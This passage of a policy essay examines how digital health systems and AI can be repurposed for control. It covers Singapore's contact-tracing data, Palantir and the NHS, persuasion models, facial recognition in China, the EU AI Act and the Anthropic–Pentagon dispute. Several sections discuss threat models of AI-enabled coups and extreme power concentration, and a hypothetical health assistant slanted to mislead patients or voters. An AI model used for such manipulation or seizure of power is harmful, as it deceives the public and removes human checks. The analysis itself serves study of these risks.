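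The government acknowledged its error on 8 January in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and promised a law, which parliament passed in early February. The law allows the police to use the data only to investigate seven categories of crime, including terrorism, murder, rape and drug offences. An officer who breaks the rules can face a fine of S$20,000 and two years in prison, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. The law protects Singaporeans better than the rules in January, when the police could have asked for the data in any investigation, but less than Balakrishnan had promised.

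Other countries built contact-tracing apps that never created a central record of who had met whom. The computer scientist Carmela Troncoso and colleagues, mostly in Europe, published one such design in 2020, and Apple and Google built a similar one into their phones. Each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to derive short codes, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth and changes every few minutes. Nearby phones store the codes they receive for about two weeks. An owner who tests positive can choose to upload her daily keys to a server. The other phones download those keys, derive the codes from them and check for matches among the codes they have stored. A phone that finds enough matches warns its owner, and nobody else learns about it.

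Police with a warrant for that server would get a list of random numbers belonging to people who had tested positive, with no names, places or contacts. They could still seize somebody's phone, but they couldn't search a whole population.

Germany shows how much the design mattered, because people there used both kinds of app. The official Corona-Warn-App followed the decentralised design. Many restaurants and bars also registered their guests with a private app called Luca, which kept encrypted contact details on central servers. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating a man's death got the local health office to obtain a restaurant's guest details through Luca, and then contacted 21 possible witnesses. German infection law forbade this but did not prevent it, and prosecutors later apologised. Users of the official app did not have to rely on the ban, because that app held no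 such list for police to request.

The decentralised apps also worked. In *Nature* in 2021, the epidemiologist Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated that the one in England and Wales had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020, depending on the method. The drawback was that health officials couldn't use the app to see where outbreaks had started.

Apple and Google also had a large say in the choice. Britain first built a centralised app but dropped it in June 2020, partly because Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth kept it from detecting iPhones reliably. Two American companies had in effect overruled a government on a matter of public health. The result was good for privacy, but the way it came about gives people who worry about unaccountable operators some reason for concern.

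A national health assistant could copy only some of this. It could keep medical records at each hospital or on the patient's phone, and request them only when a doctor needs them. But whoever runs a waiting list has to know who is on it, so someone would still hold the list and could tamper with it.

### Palantir and the NHS

The NHS in England runs its Federated Data Platform on software from Palantir, the company that makes ELITE. The platform combines hospital data on matters such as waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. Palantir won the £330 million contract in 2023. On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told parliament that the contract would run until March 2029, although the government could have ended it in March 2027, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*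 (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a replacement will start in late 2027 and should take about 18 months. Frith did not rule out a new bid from Palantir.

Campaigners who wanted Palantir out reacted in opposite ways to the announcement that its NHS contract will end in 2029. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrates the end of the contract, while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, complains that ministers are continuing it for two more years when they could have told Palantir to leave. Two parliamentary committees had called on the government to end the contract, according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*.

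The main established fact is that the NHS depends on Palantir. Frith himself wants less reliance on any single supplier, and the government expects to need more than two years to switch, even after deciding to look for another one. Marsden (2026) reports in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that Palantir credits its software with more operations and faster discharges, while MPs and doctors question its value.

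The other objections are fears about what could happen. Critics point to Palantir's work for ICE and the Israeli military. Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir*, also cite the hostility of Palantir's co-founder, Peter Thiel, to the health service. NHS England says Palantir may process the data only on the NHS's instructions and may not use them for its own purposes. None of these objections is evidence that anybody has repurposed patients' data through the platform.

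They may also direct attention to the wrong operator. Palantir's defence in the Medicaid affair was that its customers control their own data, but in that case the customer was the problem. A milder version of the affair happened in England without Palantir. From January 2017, a formal agreement let the Home Office, the British interior ministry, ask the NHS for the addresses of suspected immigration offenders, and it made thousands of requests. Doctors and the House of Commons health committee objected, and the government suspended most of the arrangement in May 2018. Using a British supplier would protect the NHS from a foreign company that raised its prices or withdrew its software, but it would not stop a home secretary from seeking patients' addresses.

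### What made the changes easy

Critics of digital health systems tend to blame four things when officials repurpose them: central records, checks that control access to everyday activities, an emergency and a vague legal purpose. The cases support some of these explanations better than others.

Central control over records or codes is the only feature present in every case. In Zhengzhou, at CMS and in Singapore, a few people in one organisation could reach anybody in the system without asking a hospital or a doctor.

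Only the Zhengzhou officials used a gate. TraceTogether was about to become one, but the Singapore police wanted its data to find out where people had been, and ICE wanted Medicaid data to find out where people lived. As in the imagined country, victims discovered the gate much sooner than the searches of records. The depositors in Zhengzhou knew within hours. Medicaid patients learned about the transfer of their data from the press, and Singaporeans learned that police had used TraceTogether data in a murder investigation because a member of parliament asked a question.

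An emergency helps explain why so many people accepted health codes and contact tracing so quickly. But officials can repurpose a health system for control without one. Medicaid dates from 1965, and the officials who repurposed it had no health crisis to cite.

ICE and Balakrishnan both made clear promises, so "vague" doesn't quite describe the legal problem either. Neither promise was a law, and in each case an older, more general law gave the authorities access anyway. Anyone who had compared the promise with the law beforehand could have seen this. In Zhengzhou, the officials ignored the clear purpose of a red code.

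### How often it happens

Someone who favours digital health services could object that these cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they don't show how often such systems are misused. Journalists and lawyers write about the systems that officials misuse, and rarely about those used only as intended. Dozens of countries ran contact-tracing apps, and Singapore's is well known largely because the police used its data.

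This matters a great deal for how much money a country should spend, or how much delay it should accept, to prevent operators from using a health system for control. It doesn't affect the claim that they can do so, since one case is enough to prove that.

A fair count would start from a list of systems made before anyone knew which ones officials would misuse. *MIT Technology Review* started a list of contact-tracing apps in May 2020, but it rated them largely on their rules and design. The TraceTogether case showed that published rules can be a poor guide to what the police are allowed to do.

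Australia is closer to a fair sample, though a very small one. Its eight states and territories collected check-in data from visitors to shops, pubs and other venues. According to Australian news reports, police in three of the eight had asked for the data at least six times in total by September 2021. Police in Western Australia and Queensland got some of it, and Victoria's health department refused every request. By then, Western Australia had passed a law against the practice.

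Repurposing seems fairly common once a useful record exists, since it happened in two places out of eight in less than a year. This is not evidence that political abuse is common, because the Australian police were investigating crimes such as a murder and the theft of a police officer's gun, and most people would probably sympathise with them. Of all the cases here, only Zhengzhou involved officials using a health system to stop a protest.

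Hidden cases bias the count in the other direction. The Medicaid transfer became public because of a leak, and the patients might never have known otherwise. A search of medical records can't be counted if no insider reports it and no politician asks about it. The known cases therefore omit undiscovered abuses as well as systems that were never abused, and it is hard to judge which omission is larger.

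A clean record also gives little assurance that a system won't be misused later. In 2024, a researcher counting abuses would have listed Medicaid among the systems that had not been misused, because ICE had kept its promise for more than ten years. If a government had a 1% chance each year of repurposing a given national health system (an invented figure), the chance of this happening at least once in thirty years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. In reality the risk would vary from year to year. It may be close to zero under one government and jump when the next takes office with different priorities, and by then the records already exist. A patient who gave Medicaid her address in 2015 had no way of knowing that ICE would seek it in 2025.

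## Does influence gather in few hands, and does it last?

Officials may eventually repurpose a health system, but patients who can leave it and voters who can dismiss the officials still have some defence. They lose that defence if influence gathers in few hands and stays there. Concentration and permanence need not occur together. A governing party with the most persuasive AI in the country might still lose the next election, and a dictator nobody can remove may be very bad at persuading people.

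Power is still spread fairly widely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. But almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so most people already have little protection against their rulers.

### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

If every party, company and ministry has a persuasive AI, their efforts might offset one another. Some evidence for this predates chatbots. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that people who read equally strong arguments from both sides tended to end up with opinions close to those they would have held without reading either. But this offsetting requires both messages to reach the same person, and a parent who asks a national health assistant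 about a vaccine hears only one side.

Rivals in politics also take turns in office, and each can try to shape the public that the next one inherits. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this mathematically. An "elite" governs, and there are two possible policies. In each period, events determine which one the elite wants. The elite then decides how far to shift public opinion, at a cost, and the policy with majority support becomes law. If the public is split exactly in half, the elite gets its choice.

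Suppose the choice is between strict and loose quarantine rules. The elite wants strict rules in a year of bad flu and loose ones in a mild year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Getting its way is worth 100 each time. Moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/4, so a shift of 10 points costs 25 and a shift of 20 costs 100. (These numbers are invented. Kunievsky assumes only that large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, since a few people are much easier to win over than a whole society.)

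Now suppose that 80% of the public favours strict rules and the flu is bad. The elite also wants strict rules, so it gets them without having to change opinion. If the flu is mild next year, the elite will want loose rules, but to get them it would have to move opinion by 30 points, at a cost of 225 for a benefit of 100. Starting early wouldn't help enough to make this worthwhile, so the elite leaves opinion alone.

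Then AI halves the cost of persuasion. Moving opinion 30 points at once would cost 112.5, which is still more than the 100 the elite would gain. But the elite can move opinion 10 points this year for 12.5, and the other 20 next year for 50 if the flu turns out to be mild. It would then gain 100 − 50 = 50. The chance of a mild year is even, so the 12.5 spent this year brings an average gain of 25 next year. The elite therefore pays to weaken public support for the policy it wants today.

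Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion where it is or moves it closer to an even split. A divided public is useful to the elite because only a few people have to change sides when the elite changes its mind. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split, since the elite can afford to intervene in cases where it would previously have done nothing.

Kunievsky then adds a rival elite that always wants the opposite policy and governs in alternate periods. An evenly divided public is now a risk to the incumbent, because the successor can tip it just as cheaply. At the original prices, the successor would move opinion by up to 20 points. An incumbent who wants strict rules and finds 60% support for them might therefore spend 25 to raise support to 70%, so that overturning the majority is no longer worthwhile for the successor. If next year's flu is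 bad, the incumbent still gets strict rules, which is worth 50 on average. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks", and in this case competition between elites leaves the public more united.

However, this only works while persuasion is fairly expensive. At half the original price, the incumbent would need about 78% support to be safe. At a tenth of the price, no level of support is safe, because a successor could overturn even a unanimous public for 62.5. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, when persuasion is very cheap, both elites move the public back to an even split rather than leaving people alone.

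The model assumes that elites can change public opinion and that it then stays the same until someone pays to change it again. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of a conversation's effect had faded after a month, so a semi-lock might need constant and costly upkeep. In the model, only the elite in office can persuade people in a given period. This leaves out the case where both sides argue at once, which is when their messages are most likely to cancel out. The model also uses "polarisation" to mean a nearly even split in opinion, not hostility between the two sides.

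The model is still useful for detecting concentrated influence. A government that can tip an evenly divided public either way has more power than one with the loyal support of 80% of the public, which looks powerful in the polls but may be stuck with the policy its supporters like. The more powerful government's polls would look like those of an ordinary, closely fought democracy.

### Can users go elsewhere?

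People who reject the idea of lasting concentration usually point out that AI suppliers compete, so users can switch. They have a good case at present. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as fairly interchangeable, and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another.

Health records make it harder to switch AI assistants, though how much harder depends on who holds the original. When a ChatGPT user connects her hospital records, OpenAI gets a copy and the hospital keeps the original, so in principle she could connect it to a competing service too. She would find it harder to take along what the operator had built up itself, such as three years of conversations about her migraines, or the health file that Ant's Afu keeps on each user. Even with her test results, a new assistant wouldn't know that she had already tried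 cutting out coffee. For most people this is a nuisance, but for someone with a complicated chronic illness it might be reason enough to stay.

A competitor to the national health assistant could not move a patient up the waiting list for a hip operation, even with a perfect copy of her records, because the ministry controls the list. Competition between AI companies therefore protects patients much better against bad advice than against unfair allocation of care, and allocating care gives an operator more control than giving advice does.

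Habit also keeps people with the same supplier. The best evidence comes from web search, where switching takes only a few clicks. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment with Americans who used Google on their computers. When the researchers made people choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points of market share. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back.

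So many people would be content with a rival service but never try it, and many accept whatever someone else sets up for them. This is a problem if the clinic or the phone maker picks the health assistant. It is more encouraging for a regulator, because habits that change after a two-week trial don't lock people in very firmly.

Competition might not last. Cotra worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so that capabilities improve very fast. A three-month lead matters little when it means a slightly better chatbot, but it could matter enormously if it meant progress that now takes years. She also expects people to need AI for protection against other AI. Auditors may need it to catch fast and subtle fraud, and ordinary people may need it to filter out propaganda before they see it. People could then hardly give up AI, even if they could still choose between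 suppliers.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a more hopeful possibility, in which citizens use their own AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against what the same politicians said before. At present this takes time and expertise that few voters have. Page thinks making it easier could strengthen citizens' position relative to politicians, much as it might help patients deal with doctors. But Page's fact-checker and Cotra's propaganda filter could be the same software. It weakens anyone who wants to mislead voters if they choose from several versions and can compare them, but if nearly everyone uses the one that came with their phone, whoever runs it has a great deal of influence over their political beliefs.

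### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a monopoly on influence could be temporary if people kept some other power over their rulers. In 1741 the philosopher David Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are so many of them, and that rulers therefore have "nothing to support them but opinion". Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt could rule his subjects without their support, driving them like animals, but he still had to win over the soldiers who did this for him.

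Dean Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that rulers may soon be able to govern without depending on their people. Autonomous machines might replace soldiers and police officers, data centres might produce the revenue that now comes from human labour, and software could do much of the office work. A ruler would probably need all three to become independent. A ruler with robot police but an empty treasury would still have to bargain with taxpayers, and a rich ruler with human police would still have to keep the police happy.

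If all three came about, Ball thinks the public might have little or no say in negotiations. Elections could continue, but people would have nothing to withhold if a government ignored the result. His title comes from James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers" (limits that exist only on paper) could restrain people who want power.

Ball wants rival centres of power to check one another, and collective action against the gravest risks to be as narrow as possible. He does not conclude that power should be as dispersed as possible, because a world in which any individual could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. His employer would probably find narrow rules convenient, although Ball writes that the views are his own and that no company or oligopoly should control the economy.

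Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition could concentrate influence without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers with AI because it does the job better or for less, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. The winners then use their money to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement. Governments come under similar pressure, and one funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues believe humanity as a whole could eventually lose its influence for good. That would be a different disaster from rule by a few people, who would presumably lose their influence too, but a small group could hold power for a long time before that happened.

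Oil states provide a partial test, because their governments can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not, in general, made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil, and has remained one. Norway's case fits a prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for states to serve their citizens, but that existing democracies might carry on for at least a while. But every oil state still needs soldiers and clerks, so none of them shows what happens when a government can do without those too.

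This argument is about cooperation rather than influence, and a ruler who doesn't need anybody's cooperation has less reason to persuade anybody. In Kunievsky's model, the elite spends money on persuasion only because decisions require a majority. If AI will make propaganda irresistible and also make the public irrelevant, these dangers should peak at different times.

They could still combine if persuasion came first. A government that still needs voters, police officers and nurses could persuade them to accept changes that later make them dispensable. Each change might be sensible on its own terms. The national health assistant really does save money when it takes over from receptionists, and a police force with too few recruits really does need cameras. Nobody has to believe anything false. By the time people wanted to object, the staff who might have refused an order would be gone. (A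 group might also use AI to seize power by force, a separate route that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine.)

Influence could also make concentrated power more comfortable to live under. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the researcher Rose Hadshar described a future America that still holds elections, but where the candidate offering the most generous handouts wins. People go along with it because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears. Those oligarchs might be able to stay in power without public approval, but if they could win it through persuasion, they would not have to test that.

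### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps rulers stay in control comes from facial recognition in China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from companies that make facial recognition software, and separated purchases by the police and other security agencies from those by bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks.

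Researchers found that local security agencies in China bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Cities with growing economies might have had both more unrest and more purchases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

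It is harder to find out whether the software works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues looked at how places responded to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. The weather had less effect where security agencies had already acquired more facial recognition. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no such difference, which suggests that policing mattered, not just the wealth or modernity of the local government.

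Two other results bear on whether such control lasts. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest were producing about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's demand for control therefore helped improve the technology it used for control. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and more of the jobs went to skilled desk staff. This second result is about as close as existing data come to Ball's argument. The police still needed people, but fewer, and a small, skilled staff may be easier to keep loyal than a large force on the streets.

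Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that AI keeps the Chinese government in power. They claim only that AI accounts for part of the government's ability to coerce people. A technology can make protests rarer without being able to stop a large one. The study's data end before the protests of 2022, when frustration with COVID lockdowns spread across the country and people held up blank sheets of paper to criticise the national leadership. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that this happened despite heavy censorship and surveillance, and that Chinese people still protest over land seizures, unpaid wages and corruption.

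Other governments are buying similar systems. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), researchers found in March 2026 that eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, over $470 million of it in Nigeria. Nobody has yet measured the effects in these countries as Beraja and his co-authors did in China, and cameras may achieve much less where the police can't keep them running.

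Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including American number plate readers, British vans with facial recognition cameras, and a surveillance platform in China. They found that many of the same features help governments abuse such systems in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. The shared features include administrative data put to police use, rules too weak to deter misuse, and human checks that staff ignored in practice. The Medicaid affair fits this description well. But they chose systems already used for surveillance or policing, so the comparison doesn't show how common these features are. Shared weaknesses also don't mean equal repression, since a British campaigner can still take the police to court.

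The comparison also complicates the case for dispersing AI. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems could be as much trouble as centralised ones, because so many agencies and companies share responsibility that nobody has to answer for the whole. Splitting up an operator makes it harder for one person to misuse everything at once, but victims may then struggle to find out whom to sue.

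### An estimate of the extreme case

Few people have estimated how likely an extreme concentration of power is. In November 2026, an author who posts as nonplus estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

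The 23% estimate assumes that both conditions are met. Someone who gave that an even chance would get 0.5 × 23%, or about 12%, plus the risk from worlds where they aren't both met. The ranges around the estimate are also wide. It combines the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. A different careful person could easily have arrived at 5% or 50%.

The breakdown is more informative than the total because it depends on an argument we can examine. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus thinks these are less likely mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

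That argument is fairly convincing today, when governments have armies and AI companies don't. It becomes weaker if armies come to depend on a company's AI, as Cotra expects they eventually will. The 8% also understates how much companies matter, because in one of the two largest routes the elected leader needs a company as a partner.

Control of the whole future by fewer than 25 people is also an extremely demanding standard. Permanent rule over a single country would fall far short of it. Something like that must be more likely to happen somewhere than the global version, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely. If nonplus is right that most of the danger comes from heads of government, rules that restrain only companies would miss most of it.

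## How far can national law and courts restrain those who run the systems?

If most of the danger comes from heads of government, people depend mainly on their own country's law for protection. The fourth premise of the case for cross-border institutions is that national law often can't protect them, because firms operate across borders and a government may itself be the abuser.

Most constitutions deal with the second problem by dividing power. A parliament makes the law, a ministry carries it out, and a court can stop the ministry if it breaks the law. Newspapers tell voters what they are all doing. In a federal country, one level of government can sue another, as California and other states did over the Medicaid records. People can also change their doctor, their app or, as a last resort, their country, which puts some pressure on an operator even if nobody wins a lawsuit.

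All of these checks work only if somebody outside the operator can see the abuse, somebody with authority over the abuser is willing to use it, and the remedy comes in time to do some good. In the Medicaid case, a leak exposed the abuse and a federal judge could bind the agencies, but the rulings came too late to be a full remedy because copies of the file had already spread. In Zhengzhou, the depositors saw the red codes at once, but only the Communist Party had the authority to punish the officials responsible.

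### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU has probably the strongest law on these matters. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain practices outright and has applied since 2 February 2025. Since that August, a company that breaks it can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
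2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them, to somebody else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

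Suppose the country with the national health assistant belonged to the EU, and an official told the assistant not to mention the smelting works to people with a cough. Article 5 would probably prohibit this, although somebody would have to find the instruction before the law could be enforced. The ministry would be using an AI system to deliberately mislead residents about why they are ill, though its lawyers might argue that silence is not a "technique". Residents who have never heard of the danger can't make an informed decision about a lung test, so some would skip a test they would otherwise have had, and an undiagnosed lung disease is a significant harm.

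A slight slant is harder to catch. Suppose a drug company secretly pays the operator to describe its blood pressure tablet a little more favourably than a cheaper one that works just as well. If two million patients ask about such tablets, and one in a hundred switches and pays €20 a year more, the 20,000 who switch lose €400,000 a year between them. Hiding the payment is deceptive, but such a small change in wording may not "appreciably" impair anybody's judgement, no patient could prove that she would have chosen the other tablet, and none suffers significant harm individually. A regulator could try to add the losses up, because Article 5 mentions groups and the European Commission's guidelines allow for scale and cumulative effects, but I am not confident that case would succeed. EU consumer law would be a better basis for action, because it forbids traders to hide that a recommendation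 is paid for.

Consumer law offers little help if a ministry slants the assistant's answers for political reasons. The assistant might credit the governing party with shorter queues whenever someone asks about waiting times. If two million voters ask and one in a hundred changes sides, those 20,000 votes are enough to decide a close election. Yet it is hard to name anyone the answer harmed in the sense Article 5 requires.

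Two papers criticise the AI Act along these lines. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) finds that existing frameworks, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, deal mostly with harm to individuals and have few tools for damage that appears only in the aggregate. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces the problem to laws that treat AI as a product, to be checked mainly when it enters the market. It proposes extending the separation of powers to AI by treating some systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. That seems a poor fit for AI that obeys its operator, since it could draw attention away from the operator.

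### Scoring people and reusing their records

Article 5 also bans social scoring. An AI system may not evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. An assistant that rated patients' civic conduct and delayed operations for those with unpaid fines would break this rule. The three extra points for districts that vote for the government are a less clear case, because the ministry could claim that it had classified places rather than people. Ordinary discrimination law might deal with them better, if a statistician could obtain the list.

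A ministry could also avoid the Act by not using AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not those that only carry out rules written by people. A booking system with the rule "no appointment for anyone with unpaid fines" would probably fall outside it. The red codes in Zhengzhou probably would too, because employees changed the entries themselves.

The Act also requires automatic logs and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who is entitled to health care and those that triage emergency patients. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most such uses. The EU has therefore banned manipulation well before requiring the logs that might reveal it. Many member states also missed the August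 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

The European Health Data Space, a separate regulation in force since March 2025, covers the reuse of medical records. From March 2029, when most of these rules begin to apply, researchers, companies and public bodies that want to reuse health data will need a permit from a national health data access body. They will normally work inside a secure system, on data without patients' names. The regulation forbids them to use the data to

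- take decisions that harm a person or group, if the decisions have legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects;
- discriminate in job offers, or offer people worse terms for goods and services such as insurance and credit;
- advertise or market anything;
- develop harmful products, such as illegal drugs, tobacco or weapons;
- do anything that conflicts with ethical rules in national law.

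The access body can revoke a permit if somebody breaks these rules. This would stop an insurer from mining the records, and would make it much harder for a ministry to pick out strike organisers under cover of research. But an interior ministry doesn't need to apply for a permit if a police statute lets it demand records directly from a hospital. Singapore's police used a general power of this kind to get contact-tracing data. EU data protection law allows member states to limit privacy rights for criminal investigations and public security, as long as the limits are necessary and proportionate.

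This EU law is "national" only in a loose sense, since twenty-seven states made it together and it binds even governments that voted against it. The EU's Court of Justice can also penalise a government that disobeys, as it did in October 2021 when it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over judicial independence. The EU can deter a company as large as Google with fines, which Estonia alone could hardly do. The best law available is therefore some evidence in favour of shared institutions, and weak evidence that countries can manage alone. The sharing is incomplete, though, because national authorities do much of the enforcement, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for national security.

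### When a company refuses its government

Courts in the United States can overrule a president, although the country has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In 2026 they had to decide what the government may do to a company that tries to limit how officials use its AI.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that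 AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke a law to compel it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, and accused it of trying to seize a "veto power" over military operations.

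Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and she thought that term poorly described a supplier that openly argued over its contract. She also pointed out that the official who wrote the risk assessment had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

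The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute it applied covers manipulation by "any person", and according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

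On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider boycott is void.

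The courts protected Anthropic fairly well. The dispute was public, a judge had authority over the agencies, and her first order came within a month, before Anthropic lost the billions of dollars in revenue that it feared losing. People whom the surveillance might target gained much less. Neither court limited what the government may do with AI, and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had plenty of others. Anthropic also couldn't have checked whether the department was following its terms, because it can't see what the department asks Claude to do.

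Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the company was wrong to try. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says the military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. He has a point, since nobody elected Amodei, and a supplier that can veto surveillance might later veto something more popular. But if suppliers shouldn't set these limits, the protection has to come from the law, and Amodei's complaint was that the law had not caught up. On the other side, 17 former national security officials warned that the appeals court's ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

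Companies' limits on military use of their models may be negotiable. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a leaked memo in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because they can't see how the Pentagon uses either company's models.

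### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. The heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. The agreement, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, sets out four steps for each company, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

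Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that it is not legally enforceable. No court can therefore order a company to hire the auditor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. They can prosecute crimes, but breaking the agreement is not a crime. A regulator might have a case against a company that advertised audits it had never carried out, but only under older law against deceiving consumers.

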